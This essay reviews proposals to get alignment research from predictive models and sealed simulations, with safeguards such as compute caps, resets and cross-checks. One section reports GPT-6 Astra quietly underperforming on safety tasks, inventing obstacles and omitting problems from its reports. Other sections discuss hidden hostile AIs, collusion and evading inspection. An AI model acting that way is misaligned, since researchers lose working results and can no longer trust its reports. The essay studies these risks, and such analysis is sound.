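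A hostile AI might also appear during the predicted period. Lucassen and Hubinger think ten years of predicted history might be fine, but expect a world left to itself for a thousand years to build an unaligned AI at some point. Jermyn's 2,000-year ban is meant to prevent this. The discussion of Jermyn's post also covered a further rule forbidding the predicted people to run their own simulations. Jermyn guessed that a world with such a rule might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. One commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was making the world behave oddly in order to get simulated. The commenter argued that we assume our own world has no such AI today, but if a predicted future is very unlikely to follow from our present, more of its probability comes from other pasts, many of which may be dangerous. Jermyn saw no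 reason for a model trained on so much real text to favour short descriptions, as the universal prior does, and asked why such an AI was more likely than people simply doing something odd.

### Why asking about the present does not help

If the future may contain hostile AI, the designers could instead ask what a full solution would say if it had appeared on the forum this morning. A hidden hostile AI is less likely to exist today than in a year, but people are also much less likely to have finished the work by now. A solution that appeared today could therefore be more likely to come from a hostile AI than one that appeared in a year.

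Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a hidden hostile AI existing now, a tenth of the earlier figure, and again a 1 in 5 chance that such an AI would publish the text. Suppose also that the chance that people have solved alignment without anyone hearing about it is 1 in 10 million. The hostile source is then 200 times as likely as the human one.

The model can reason this way without having seen any text by a hostile AI. It only has to understand that such an AI could exist, and uncertainty about what other laboratories have secretly built may be enough for that. The model doesn't need to be superhuman either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. That person's advice would be unsafe to follow, and hundreds of such people might be a serious danger.

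They also mention a milder possibility, in which the model takes the prompt to describe a world where alignment research started earlier and went better. The model would then need a less strange explanation for the prompt. A designer could encourage this by removing training data that makes a solution look implausible, as long as the model did not start predicting the designer's filter.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

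Hubinger and colleagues look for remedies because the method would otherwise be safe only where AI was already likely to turn out safe. The first remedy they consider is to accept that a hostile AI may have written the text, and to make the text harmless by requiring a proof that a computer can check. They object that people can't formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and that any checking system may have flaws, especially if people also read the output. A computer can check a mathematical proof because mathematicians can state exactly what they are trying to prove, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for an AI to share our goals.

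The designers could instead describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The prompt might report that an earthquake has destroyed the main chip factories, that computing has become very expensive, or that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough alignment researchers alive to carry on for decades. But a future disaster would not rule out an AI that is already hiding, and that AI could fake the reports of the disaster. The events in the prompt therefore need to be more likely than such an AI. Suppose a war has a 1 in 100 chance, a solution afterwards has a 1 in 10 chance, and a hidden AI able to fake both has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The war and the solution together are then no more likely than the hidden AI.

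To lower the floor, developers could train a model only on old data, from a time when a hidden superintelligence would have been much less plausible, and ask it only about the period up to the present. They would lose the newest data and ideas. Alternatively, they could keep the recent data and ask about a past that went differently, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But the recent data would show that no such war took place, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign that a superintelligence had tampered with the record. It might also treat its own existence as fixed, and skew its predictions towards histories in which somebody builds it.

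Developers could also remove every AI-written document from the training data, so that the model learns that its data collection process never records an AI's work. If they miss a few, the data no longer support that conclusion. Even if they remove them all, nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its data were collected. A hostile AI could also get around the restriction by persuading a person to write the text.

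Another approach allows the predicted author to be an AI but tries to make it an aligned one. The prompt could describe a world where every major laboratory has adopted the safest known way of building AI, and where laboratories coordinate better and test more than real ones do. The designers would need to know which method is safest, and if they knew that, they could perhaps use it themselves. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider this approach more useful as a backup, in case the model predicts an AI author despite the rest of the prompt.

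The designers might first ask for something easier than a solution to alignment, such as research on how to write safe prompts. People are more likely to make progress on that, so the model is more likely to predict human authors. But the designers still need a reason to trust this first answer, and the predicted researchers may report that they know of no safe way to proceed.

Splitting the work also makes each request easier. Lucassen and Hubinger give formulas for this, using $n$ for the model's prior probability that the world contains no hidden AI and $c$ for the chance that people would meet the condition unaided. If a hidden AI would always meet the condition, the chance of a human author is

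$$\frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}.$$

With $n = 0.999$ and $c = 1/10{,}000$, the chance of a human author is about 9%. If the task divides into two independent halves, each with $c = 1/100$, the chance is about 91% for each half and 83% for both.

The gain disappears if the second half depends on the results of the first. The designers would then have to put those results into the next prompt, and years of research that turn up overnight are even less likely than research that takes years. This makes serial thinking, the main attraction of a long simulation, hard to obtain safely. (Repeating one safe day, instead of predicting far ahead, is a related way to keep each period short.)

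The risk also accumulates over many requests. If each of 50 answers independently has a 2% chance of a hostile author, there is about a 64% chance that at least one has a hostile author. The total risk grows more slowly if the chances are linked. In the extreme case, whether hostile AI is likely is already fixed in the model and only the designers are unsure, so either all the answers come from people or none do.

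The last remedy in the paper is to make easier requests. The designers could list requests in order of difficulty and stop where the answers stop improving, since a harder request would only add risk. The authors also believe that conditioning can't safely go beyond what some group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. They hope this would be enough to align the next generation of models, though it is far less than a sealed researcher with unbounded compute could hope to achieve.

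The acceptable risk depends on the alternatives. Lucassen and Hubinger advise against asking for any event whose probability is below the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan would succeed. If the odds of a hidden AI are 1 to 999 and the other plan has an even chance, the minimum is about 1 in 1,000. If the other plan works only one time in ten, the minimum falls to about 1 in 9,000. People who think they would almost certainly fail otherwise could justify requests that would be reckless for anyone else, which is worrying because they may be too pessimistic.

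Jermyn had earlier suggested a way to expose a hostile author. In his example, the model plays Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who might be a genuine helper, an overconfident human or an unaligned AI biding its time. The designers add to the prompt that the leaders of a desperate country have promised their military hardware to any superhuman AI that will help them destroy an enemy. A hostile Alice should accept the offer, while a friendly one should refuse because of the harm. The designers can then ask the model how things look to people in that world. But Alice may find the offer too convenient and suspect a trap, so Jermyn recommends describing it as vaguely as possible and letting the model fill in plausible details. Even a perfect trap would miss an AI that acts only very subtly, such as by nudging human culture towards its goal over a million years.

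### Predictors inside the predicted world

Predictions can cause trouble even without a hostile AI, because the predicted world may contain people who consult predictive models. Suppose a model forecasts that a share price will fall, investors read the forecast and sell, and the price falls. A forecast of a rise might also have come true. A model that accounts for its own influence may output whichever prediction most reliably makes itself true. This favors very stable futures, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers would reject a forecast that looked terrible, so the model may favor predictable futures that only look good.

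The designers could commit to ignoring the prediction whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number, and then have the model predict what happens when it does. The prediction would then have no readers to influence. But the model may assign some probability to a hidden AI having rigged the generator, and other predictive models in that world may still be predicting what this one would have written. The paper therefore concludes that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI, friendly or hostile, which is harder to arrange than excluding only hostile AI.

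### People who notice that they are simulated

If a one-in-a-million number comes up just when somebody would need it for a simulation, the people in the predicted world also have some reason to think they are in one. Christiano's researcher learns that she is in a simulation from the note on her desk, and the designers chose her partly because they expected her to take it well. The people in a prediction, however, have not agreed to anything, and they are supposed to behave as they would in an ordinary year at work.

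Some real people believe that they live in a simulation, and a good prediction should include them. The belief becomes a problem if the predicted people have evidence that their real counterparts would lack, and begin to act on the world outside. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a company run by repeatedly predicting what Bill Gates would say in an interview. The predicted Gates might gather from the questions that somebody is using his answers to run a business and conclude that he isn't real, and nobody knows what he would do then.

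The predicted researchers could discover that they are in a prediction by noticing an error in their world. The model may be able to prevent this, since it also predicts their thoughts, but researchers who can't notice inconsistencies are not very good stand-ins for real ones. A strange enough prompt could also reveal the prediction without any error. If every chip factory burns down in the same week and several alignment researchers then receive generous funding for life, they may well wonder whether their world is a prediction.

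Simulated alignment researchers are especially likely to guess that they are in a simulation, because they have read the papers that propose simulating them. Some might write as clearly as they can for the reader outside. Others might try to bargain, or write whatever they think will keep their world running. The designers can reduce the risk by asking only for events that could plausibly happen, but this again limits what they can get from the simulation.

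The model might reach a conclusion about its training data similar to the one Kosoy's summoned being reached about its experiences. Hubinger and colleagues do not think any prompt can fix this, because anything described in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. The model would have to assume that its data comes from one particular physical process on Earth, and they expect that the designers would need to inspect its inner workings to be confident that it makes this assumption.

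### How faithfully language models stand in for researchers

The method depends on the model actually predicting people. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model might instead be, among other things, a loose collection of rules of thumb or a deceptive agent that only behaves like a predictor. They thought training on text prediction alone was relatively unlikely to produce deception. But developers then train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. They were unsure whether the resulting model still counts as a predictor, and all their remedies apply only if it does.

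One alignment researcher used to tell newcomers to the field that language models are simulators, and that a little extra training would turn them into safe superhuman helpers, but later explained why this was wrong. Useful research involves choosing actions for their consequences, since nobody can get around a new obstacle otherwise. The language models of the time were useful without doing much of this, and the researcher had mistakenly assumed that models capable of research would be the same. A true simulation of a person would have that person's goals, and so would be as safe as the person. But developers aren't trying to build one, because they would have to give up too much ability. The simulation would also have to stay faithful while the person learned and reflected for years, which is far from anything in the training data.

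Others replied that an AI can pursue goals in its work without having one fixed goal that it pursues everywhere, and that only the fixed goal is obviously dangerous. The researcher thought such an AI would be unstable, comparing it to a person who refused free money every Tuesday, and who would regret it on Wednesday and try to change.

Another participant gave an example of how predicting text differs from imitating its author. Suppose a web page shows a scrambled string followed by the original. The author started with the original and scrambled it, but a model reading the page in order has to predict the original from the scrambled version. If the scrambling is weak, the model may learn to undo it, which the author never did and perhaps could not do. A critic replied that strong scrambling would be too hard to undo and the model would imitate the author instead, so varying the strength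 could measure how far a model is a predictor or an imitator. Nobody in the exchange reported trying this.

A model may also skip the research it is supposed to predict. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A model asked for the textbook from the year 4000 might likewise predict the book's text without working through 2,000 years of careful thought. The ban and the century of checking would then affect the book's style more than its truth, and the prompt might be no safer than a plain request for a solution.

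AI models now do real research, so there is some direct evidence on how well they stand in for researchers. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed in August that on safety work Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on testing models for sabotage, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

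OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, the two versions of a task differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

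Open refusals explain little of this, since the gap was still 5 percentage points after excluding them. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

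Zvi Mowshowitz collected other researchers' reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). Several thought that Astra was uneasy about work that resembles misuse, such as training another model to evade its monitors. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply say it did not want to help. A human researcher with the same doubts might refuse, argue or resign, but most would not quietly do worse work and invent an excuse. In this respect, Astra is a poor substitute for human researchers. Designers who relied on it might abandon a good line of research because the model had reported a problem that wasn't there.

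The tests used coding tasks and a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a pure text predictor would behave like this. According to IT之家, the gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training continued. This supports the worry that such training can turn a predictor into something else. But the result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it doesn't always produce this fault, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

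Models also reason about whether they are being tested, which researchers at a real institute seldom do, and this difference appears to grow with training. OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, o3 and later models came to reason more about how a task was being graded or overseen, even in games. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of accounts of its own work. A model that often reasons about being tested may write for whoever it thinks is grading the answer, even when the prompt describes an ordinary year of honest research.

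*the case for predictive models*, a later essay in favour of the proposal, concedes that the ideas in the 2023 paper largely failed to catch on. But a comment on the essay argues that the central danger will still matter as long as future AI systems resemble present ones, because a predictor might end up predicting the output of a deceptive AI.

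## Compute caps, bans on internal AI and other safeguards

The designers of a sealed simulation have to choose its safeguards before it starts, because nobody can step in afterwards. They could limit the computing power inside it, forbid the researchers to build AI, restart the researchers before they change too much, compare the answers of several groups, or restrict what the output file may contain. Each safeguard also limits what the researchers can do, so the designers have to consider whether the researchers could still finish the work.

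### A cap on the whole simulation

A compute cap, a fixed limit on the number of operations available, works best against the crudest methods. With $10^{26}$ operations, a brute-force search that runs each program for a trillion steps can only cover programs up to 45 bits long, which is less than six characters of text. The cap would also rule out searching through whole simulated Earths for colleagues.

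One participant in an online discussion suggested that people may need a large minimum amount of computing power, experiments and thinking time to invent catastrophic AI. If so, a cap below that minimum would protect the simulation however reckless the researchers became. The same participant thought smarter humans could probably get much further much faster, so the minimum might not apply to researchers who improve their own minds.

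The cap also has to leave enough computing power to simulate the researchers themselves. Suppose a brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, and 100 researchers work for 100 years. A year has about $3.16 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the total is

$$10^{15} \times 3.16 \times 10^7 \times 100 \times 100 \approx 3 \times 10^{26}.$$

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there notes that the largest models may have used more. A cap that allows the century of research therefore also allows at least three training runs of this size.

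The researchers would not have to exceed their budget. They would have about $10^{26}$ operations to spare if they finished 32 years early, or if 32 of them agreed at the start to shut themselves down.

This comparison depends on a very uncertain estimate of a brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second plausible. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough to match a brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's $10^{15}$. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$, within a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$, and treats it only as a convenient unit.

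Carlsmith's estimate is of the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. A sealed simulation has to reproduce a particular person, which may take far more detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second, depending on how much of the biology matters. It also describes two simplified models that large computer clusters could run today or soon. Both omit the long-term changes in connections between neurons, so the simulated brain could not form new memories, which would seriously limit its ability to do research.

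| Operations a second per brain | 100 researchers for 100 years | Number of $10^{26}$ training runs |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.03 |
| $10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 3 |
| $10^{16}$ | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | 30 |
| $10^{17}$ | $3 \times 10^{28}$ | 300 |
| $10^{21}$ | $3 \times 10^{32}$ | 3 million |
| $10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | 3,000 trillion |

The more compute it takes to simulate a person, the less a cap on total compute restrains AI. The designers could allow the research and still prevent a training run of $10^{26}$ operations only if the figure per person were $10^{13}$, and a model that uses so little compute is unlikely to be a faithful copy of anyone.

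Even then, the researchers might find a way to train an AI with less compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. He warns that a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs could miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends $10^{25}$. People who study AI for a century would probably find better algorithms too, whether or not they were looking for them.

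### A cap on what the researchers can program

The cap should apply to the computing power that the researchers can program freely. The initial program could keep one budget for running the people and their rooms, which nobody inside could use for anything else, and a separate, capped budget for running the terminal.

Suppose each of the 100 researchers has a machine that performs $10^{12}$ operations a second, roughly a laptop's speed. If the machines run continuously for a century, they perform about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in total, or one three-hundredth of $10^{26}$. That is still about as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Cautious designers would allow less, because a century of better algorithms might produce something much more capable with the same amount of computation.

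A limit on speed does not work if the researchers have unlimited time. The same 100 machines would reach $10^{26}$ operations after about 32,000 years. The designers would have to cap the total number of operations over the simulation's whole life, or cap the terminal's memory. Waiting does not get around a memory limit, since a machine with one gigabyte can never hold a 100-gigabyte model. But it can hold a small model, and nobody knows how small a dangerous one could be.

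The designers would also have to decide which compute budget copies of people run on. A single copy using $10^{15}$ operations a second would exhaust the terminal's $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in about ten years, so for the researchers to have many colleagues, the copies have to run on the protected budget. But then nobody inside should be able to edit the copies, because anyone who could rewrite a brain model could use the protected budget to run any other program. This restriction would also prevent the researchers from repairing or improving their own minds.

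Unedited people can still do arithmetic by hand, but too slowly to pose a threat. If 100 people each did one sum every ten seconds for a century, without sleeping, they would perform about $3 \times 10^{10}$ operations. One of the laptops would do the same number in a thirtieth of a second.

Machines that the researchers build out of simulated matter are a bigger problem. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, an essay about testing AIs in a virtual world, considers an inhabitant who builds a computer out of water. It proposes a tripwire that pauses the world if the computing power needed to run it suddenly rises. This would work if the simulation calculates the details of water only when somebody looks at it closely. If it follows every drop all the time, a water computer takes no more computing power to simulate than a pond, so the tripwire wouldn't detect it. Simpler physics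 would help, such as a room where objects can move only in ways listed in the initial program, but people would have to live in that room for a century.

A cap also depends on what counts as one operation. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's design, one participant suggested keeping a limit on steps but giving the terminal a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program would ever finish. Each question to the oracle would count as one step, which makes the limit nearly worthless as a safeguard. A researcher can write a program that carries out an enormous calculation, then stops if the first bit of the result is 1 and runs forever if it is 0. The oracle's answer gives her that bit. She could obtain a 1,000-character message from a brute-force superintelligence with about 8,000 questions.

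Christiano did not want a low cap. He was willing to have the terminal stop a program that ran for, say, a million years, so that the person could not hang it by accident, but he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run calculations of any size. His design relies partly on the researchers being able to simulate the outer AI in full. Under a cap, they would have to judge it from theory, but they also couldn't bring a working copy of it into the room, which closes one of the gaps in the seal.

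### Forbidding the researchers to build AI

A small terminal may still be able to run something dangerous, so the designers might also forbid AI inside the simulation. The researchers would have many reasons to break this rule, such as boredom and rivalry, and even those who wanted to obey it would have trouble telling what it covered.

A ban on neural networks would permit the brute-force agent, which has none. A ban on programs that search for ways to reach a goal would also forbid route planners, chess programs and most software for finding proofs. The designers could instead forbid anything better than a person at research, which is closer to their concern, but often they couldn't tell whether a program broke that rule without running it.

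The rule also has to address altered people. Suppose a researcher removes her need for sleep, speeds up her thinking a thousandfold, merges her memories with those of three colleagues, and then deletes the parts of herself that seem to get in the way. She may now be an AI under any sensible definition, though no single change obviously made her one.

In the real world, regulators and laboratories have other ways to control AI besides written rules. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan recommends combining capability tests with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and having outside auditors work inside the laboratories. These auditors cannot enter a sealed simulation, so the researchers would have to police themselves, or the initial program would have to police them.

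A program that inspects code before the terminal runs it must either reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones, because no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. This follows from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. A compute cap makes the question answerable in principle, since the inspector can run each program up to the limit and see what it does. But by then the program has already run, and a program that can recognise an inspection may behave well until the inspection ends.

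The designers could make the ban nearly automatic by giving the researchers no way to program anything. The terminal would offer a library, a text editor, a calculator and a program that checks proofs but does not search for them. The designers would have to choose these tools carefully, because surprisingly simple tools can be programmed. Hobbyists have built working computers inside Conway's Game of Life, and a spreadsheet can carry out any calculation that its memory allows. But designers who kept the tools simple enough could probably enforce the ban, which they could not count on doing with a written rule alone.

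Whether the researchers could finish without programmable tools depends on what they have to produce. Moral philosophy and decision theory need little more than paper, and mathematicians worked without computers for thousands of years. If the researchers only have to judge which goal an AI should have, a ban might only slow them down. If they also have to design an AI that will reliably pursue this goal, they would have to do it without testing the design. People outside the simulation would then run the first test, and they couldn't try again if it went wrong.

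A temporary ban on expensive calculations inside the simulation might keep malign ones from arising. In a discussion of QACI, a reader asked what would stop an expensive calculation that the user runs from trying to take over the process. A defender of the design replied that nothing fundamentally would, so the user has to be careful. The defender suggested that users could avoid expensive calculations altogether, wait until they had proofs that the ones they wanted to run were safe, or first build, very slowly, an AI that accepts correction and only then run such calculations.

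Another reader remarked that being able to do this seems like a large part of solving alignment. That is a fair objection to relying on the proofs early on, but the temporary ban could still be useful. The researchers could study small programs under a small compute cap, and raise the cap only as their theory improved. They would have to do the hardest part of the work unaided, and the initial program would need some way to test whether they had done it. If the researchers themselves can end the ban, it will last only as long as they are willing to wait.

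### Removing computers, or all knowledge of them

Researchers who had never heard of computers would not be tempted to build AI. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* proposes a similar safeguard for AIs that might be unaligned. The AI would grow up in a virtual world, called a simbox, with no computers, programming or mention of AI. It would not suspect that anyone was watching, so it would have no reason to fake good behaviour. According to the essay, knowing about computers would make the AI more likely to guess that it is in a simulation, to find a way out, and to think of improving itself.

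The simbox is meant for testing an AI, and using the same method on researchers in a sealed simulation would remove the subject they are supposed to study. The designers could disguise the question, for instance by asking what a village should request from an all-powerful servant who takes every order literally. The villagers might produce excellent moral philosophy, but someone outside would still have to turn it into a scoring function for an AI.

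The designers would also have trouble finding suitable people. Any alignment researcher whose brain they might record already knows what a computer is, and nobody knows how to delete that knowledge from a brain model without damaging the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring what neurons do from their structure is an unsolved problem even for much simpler purposes. The designers would probably have to raise people from childhood inside the simulation, which would take decades before any research could start and make the designers responsible for an entire society.

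This ignorance might not last. Turing described a universal computer in 1936 while working on a question in mathematical logic, before anyone had built an electronic one. Able people who spend centuries on logic and ethics are quite likely to think of it again. The simbox essay would treat progress from medieval technology to the steam engine as a sign of general intelligence, which implies that able inhabitants would invent machines. Villagers who built a programmable machine would have none of the warnings that present-day alignment researchers have read, and might build an unaligned AI without realizing the danger.

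Deceiving the simulated people is also a concern. A commenter on the essay objected that a being raised in such a world could not really give informed consent, and asked how a compassionate one would react on learning the truth. The essay's list of ways to fail includes an AI that wants revenge for its treatment. Simulated people who discovered the deception might want revenge too, and any who found the output channel could act on it.

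A 2024 plan took nearly the opposite approach. It assumed a computer that could instantly finish any finite calculation and held a perfect model of the world. The plan would copy some highly capable people, with offices, laboratories and farms, onto a simulated Earth of about two billion years ago. They would know all about the dangers of AI and would be alone on the planet, with no rival laboratories and presumably no chip factories. The plan's author expected them to build a civilisation that could delay AI for as long as it wanted.

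This gives the researchers time to learn before they can do much damage, without relying on anyone to obey a ban. But the protection weakens as they rebuild industry, and a long project requires them to rebuild much of it. The plan assumes that their descendants will be saner and better coordinated than we are. The final message is expected to come from a friendly AI built by that civilisation, so the plan postpones internal AI instead of preventing it.

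The plan also includes an alarm that stops the simulation if a hundred years pass without enough radio signals leaving the simulated atmosphere. The simulation then outputs an error message with some snapshots of what happened. The alarm is meant to prevent a later species, or an unfriendly AI, from writing the message in the researchers' place after they have died out. It would detect extinction or a collapse of industry, but not an AI that had taken over and kept the transmitters running, which such an AI could easily do.

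### Repeating one day

Regular resets limit how long the researchers have to drift, go mad or lose control of something. Vanessa Kosoy described a version for AIs that imitate researchers, comparing it to a "groundhog day". The researcher wakes up at the same moment over and over, with a written record of all her previous work but no memory of doing it. She reads the record, works for a day, adds that day's work to the record and is reset. After 36,525 repetitions, the project has had a century of work, but each version of her has run for only a day.

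Kosoy offered this as a partial remedy for predictions that reach futures with unaligned AI, since the model in the loop predicts only one day of history. Kosoy noted that an unaligned AI could still take over during that day. The risk would be smaller if the model had enough information about the world to rule out a takeover then with some confidence. In practice, the starting moment would move forward with the real date, so the day might become more dangerous as real AI improved.

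How much this helps depends on whether the outside world is the same in each repetition. Suppose the chance of a takeover by some outside laboratory is 1% a year, which comes to about 63% over a century of predicted history. The chance for a single day is about 1 in 36,000. If the world outside her room is identical in every repetition, that is also the chance for the whole loop. But if the model draws a fresh version of the world each morning, the chance over 36,525 mornings is again about 63%.

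The researcher reads different notes each day, so her mistakes vary, and she may build something dangerous after thousands of safe days. A reset can then wipe the terminal and restore her brain to its earlier state, but an AI that controlled her for one afternoon may have written that day's notes.

The next version of her would read those notes in what looks like her own handwriting. They might contain instructions for rebuilding the same AI, a false proof that it is safe, or an argument that her original aims were mistaken. She can't remember writing any of it, so she can't tell which parts are hers. A hostile process that controls the notes can therefore survive every reset, even though it exists for only part of each day.

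Notes can also go wrong without an AI. A passage with an instruction to copy it unchanged will tend to stay in the record, whether or not it is true, because the versions of the researcher who obey the instruction pass the passage on. An early mistake with such an instruction attached could last for the whole project. Self-copying programs spread in a similar way, except that here people do the copying.

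The designers could limit the damage by keeping the record short and requiring each version of her to check what she relies on. They would have to limit its length anyway. At 250 words a minute, she can read about 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. If the record grows by 2,000 words a day, it will take a full day to read after 60 days, so she must soon depend on summaries. A short summary gives a hostile author less room to manipulate her, but it also leaves out most of the reasons behind earlier conclusions.

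Some learning can't be passed on in notes. A person needs years to become good at a difficult branch of mathematics, and the researcher in the loop starts every morning only as skilled as she was on the first. Longer intervals would let her learn more, but they would also give her more time to drift or to lose control of an AI. QACI has the same problem with its week-long intervals. The ancient-Earth plan favors a single long run partly because a large graph of repeated questions has many places where a dangerous idea could enter and spread.

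Kosoy mentioned one advantage of having an AI predict a real researcher instead of running a sealed simulation. The AI can occasionally check its predictions by asking her what she would do. It might show her the record from day 9,000 and compare her response with the predicted one, which would reveal whether its model of her had drifted. If the record contained hostile material, however, the check would show it to a real person with a telephone and an internet connection, which the simulated researcher never had.

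### Comparing separate groups

The designers could run several simulations that have no contact with one another and accept an answer only if all of them agree. This is a good defence against accidents. If each simulation independently has a 10% chance of producing a malign answer, the chance that three all do so is 0.1%, and even then their answers would have to match.

Running exact copies of a research group provides no check, because a deterministic simulation gives the same result each time. The groups have to differ in their members, surroundings or order of work. Even then, some causes of failure will affect all of them. For example, they may have read the same literature and share its blind spots. If the designers defined every researcher with the same universal prior, one hostile hypothesis could impersonate them all.

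Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a shared fault corrupts every group, and that otherwise each group independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted. Suppose also that corrupted groups always give matching answers. A single group is then corrupted 9.75% of the time. Requiring three groups to agree lowers the chance of accepting a malign answer to 5.01%. Requiring a hundred to agree still leaves it at about 5%, because adding groups doesn't make the shared fault less likely.

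Hostile processes might produce matching answers even if they arose separately. Two unaligned AIs that knew about the comparison could each work out what the other would probably write. This would be easiest if both groups had built the same simple agent from the same published design. If the AIs had different goals, they might settle on an answer that served both reasonably well. They could do this without communicating, just as two people who need to meet in an unfamiliar city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main railway station.

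Honest groups, on the other hand, may well disagree. They have to answer open questions in moral philosophy, and people with different starting points may still hold different views after a century. Suppose honest groups agree only 10% of the time, and ignore every fault except the shared one. The designers then get a good answer in 9.5% of cases, a malign one in 5%, and no answer in the rest. Given that the groups agree, the chance that the answer is malign is

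$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.095} \approx 34\%.$$

The comparison has discarded nine-tenths of the good answers without making a malign answer more common. The designers could accept answers that are similar but not identical. Someone would then have to judge the similarity, and if the outer AI judges it, that AI has some influence over its own goal.

Comparing groups is more useful for intermediate results with definite answers. Two groups that each calculate how a small program behaves should agree, so a difference would reveal a mistake. The second group could instead check the first group's work for faults, but they would have to read it, and a hostile text that had captured the first group could then reach them too.

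### Rules for input and output

The most basic rule at the boundary is that the initial program takes no input. This rule is easy to enforce and shuts out the outer AI, but it also prevents anyone from correcting an error in the instructions. The researchers may spend a decade arguing about an ambiguous sentence in the note on the desk because they cannot ask its author what it means.

Researchers with enough computing power can get around the rule by simulating the outer AI. In the 2012 discussion, one participant described the separation between the AI and the researchers as a safety heuristic rather than a fundamental distinction, and said the researchers might drop it once they understood enough theory.

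The ancient-Earth plan simulates only the solar system, so that distant aliens and their AIs can't interfere with the researchers. Its author was unsure whether leaving out the rest of the galaxy might affect the Earth in unexpected ways. This boundary would exclude aliens in the same simulated universe, but it wouldn't exclude a malign hypothesis in the definition of the researchers themselves.

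The designers need a default output in case the researchers never finish. A default that makes the outer AI do nothing looks safest. In a design like Christiano's, where the output is a number for the AI to maximise, the default has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.5. If the AI expects the researchers to give its conduct a 0.2, it would score higher if they failed, so it might choose conduct that makes them fail when they simulate it. A default of 0 removes that incentive. But the researchers would presumably also give 0 to the worst possible conduct, so the AI would have no reason to prefer their failure to a catastrophe.

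A default also doesn't restrict what the AI does while it is still working out the result. In the same discussion, one participant worried that an AI with a very complicated goal might never leave its initial phase of gathering resources, and could use up the universe without producing anything of value. The designers would need to restrict the AI's conduct during that phase separately, and they can't ask the simulated researchers how, because the AI doesn't have the researchers' answer yet. A malign process would never leave the file empty if it had any use for the outer AI, so the default wouldn't apply.

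The designers could also limit how hard the outer AI pursues the output. A reply to Leake's insulated goal-program argued for an AI that optimises only mildly, and named quantilisation as the only method so far. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. With that cutoff, no kind of action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original range. If one in a million of the ordinary actions would cause a catastrophe, the quantiliser's chance of choosing one is at most 1 in 10,000, even if a malign process wrote the scores.

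This is one of the few safeguards that still work after a hostile process has captured the file. But it limits the AI to doing nothing much more impressive than a very good ordinary action. QACI's single action has to launch a better AI, and hardly any ordinary actions do that safely. The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. After 10,000 choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 63%. And it holds only if the file contains scores for actions. If the AI instead runs the file as a program, as in some versions of the insulated goal-program, ranking ordinary actions gives no protection.

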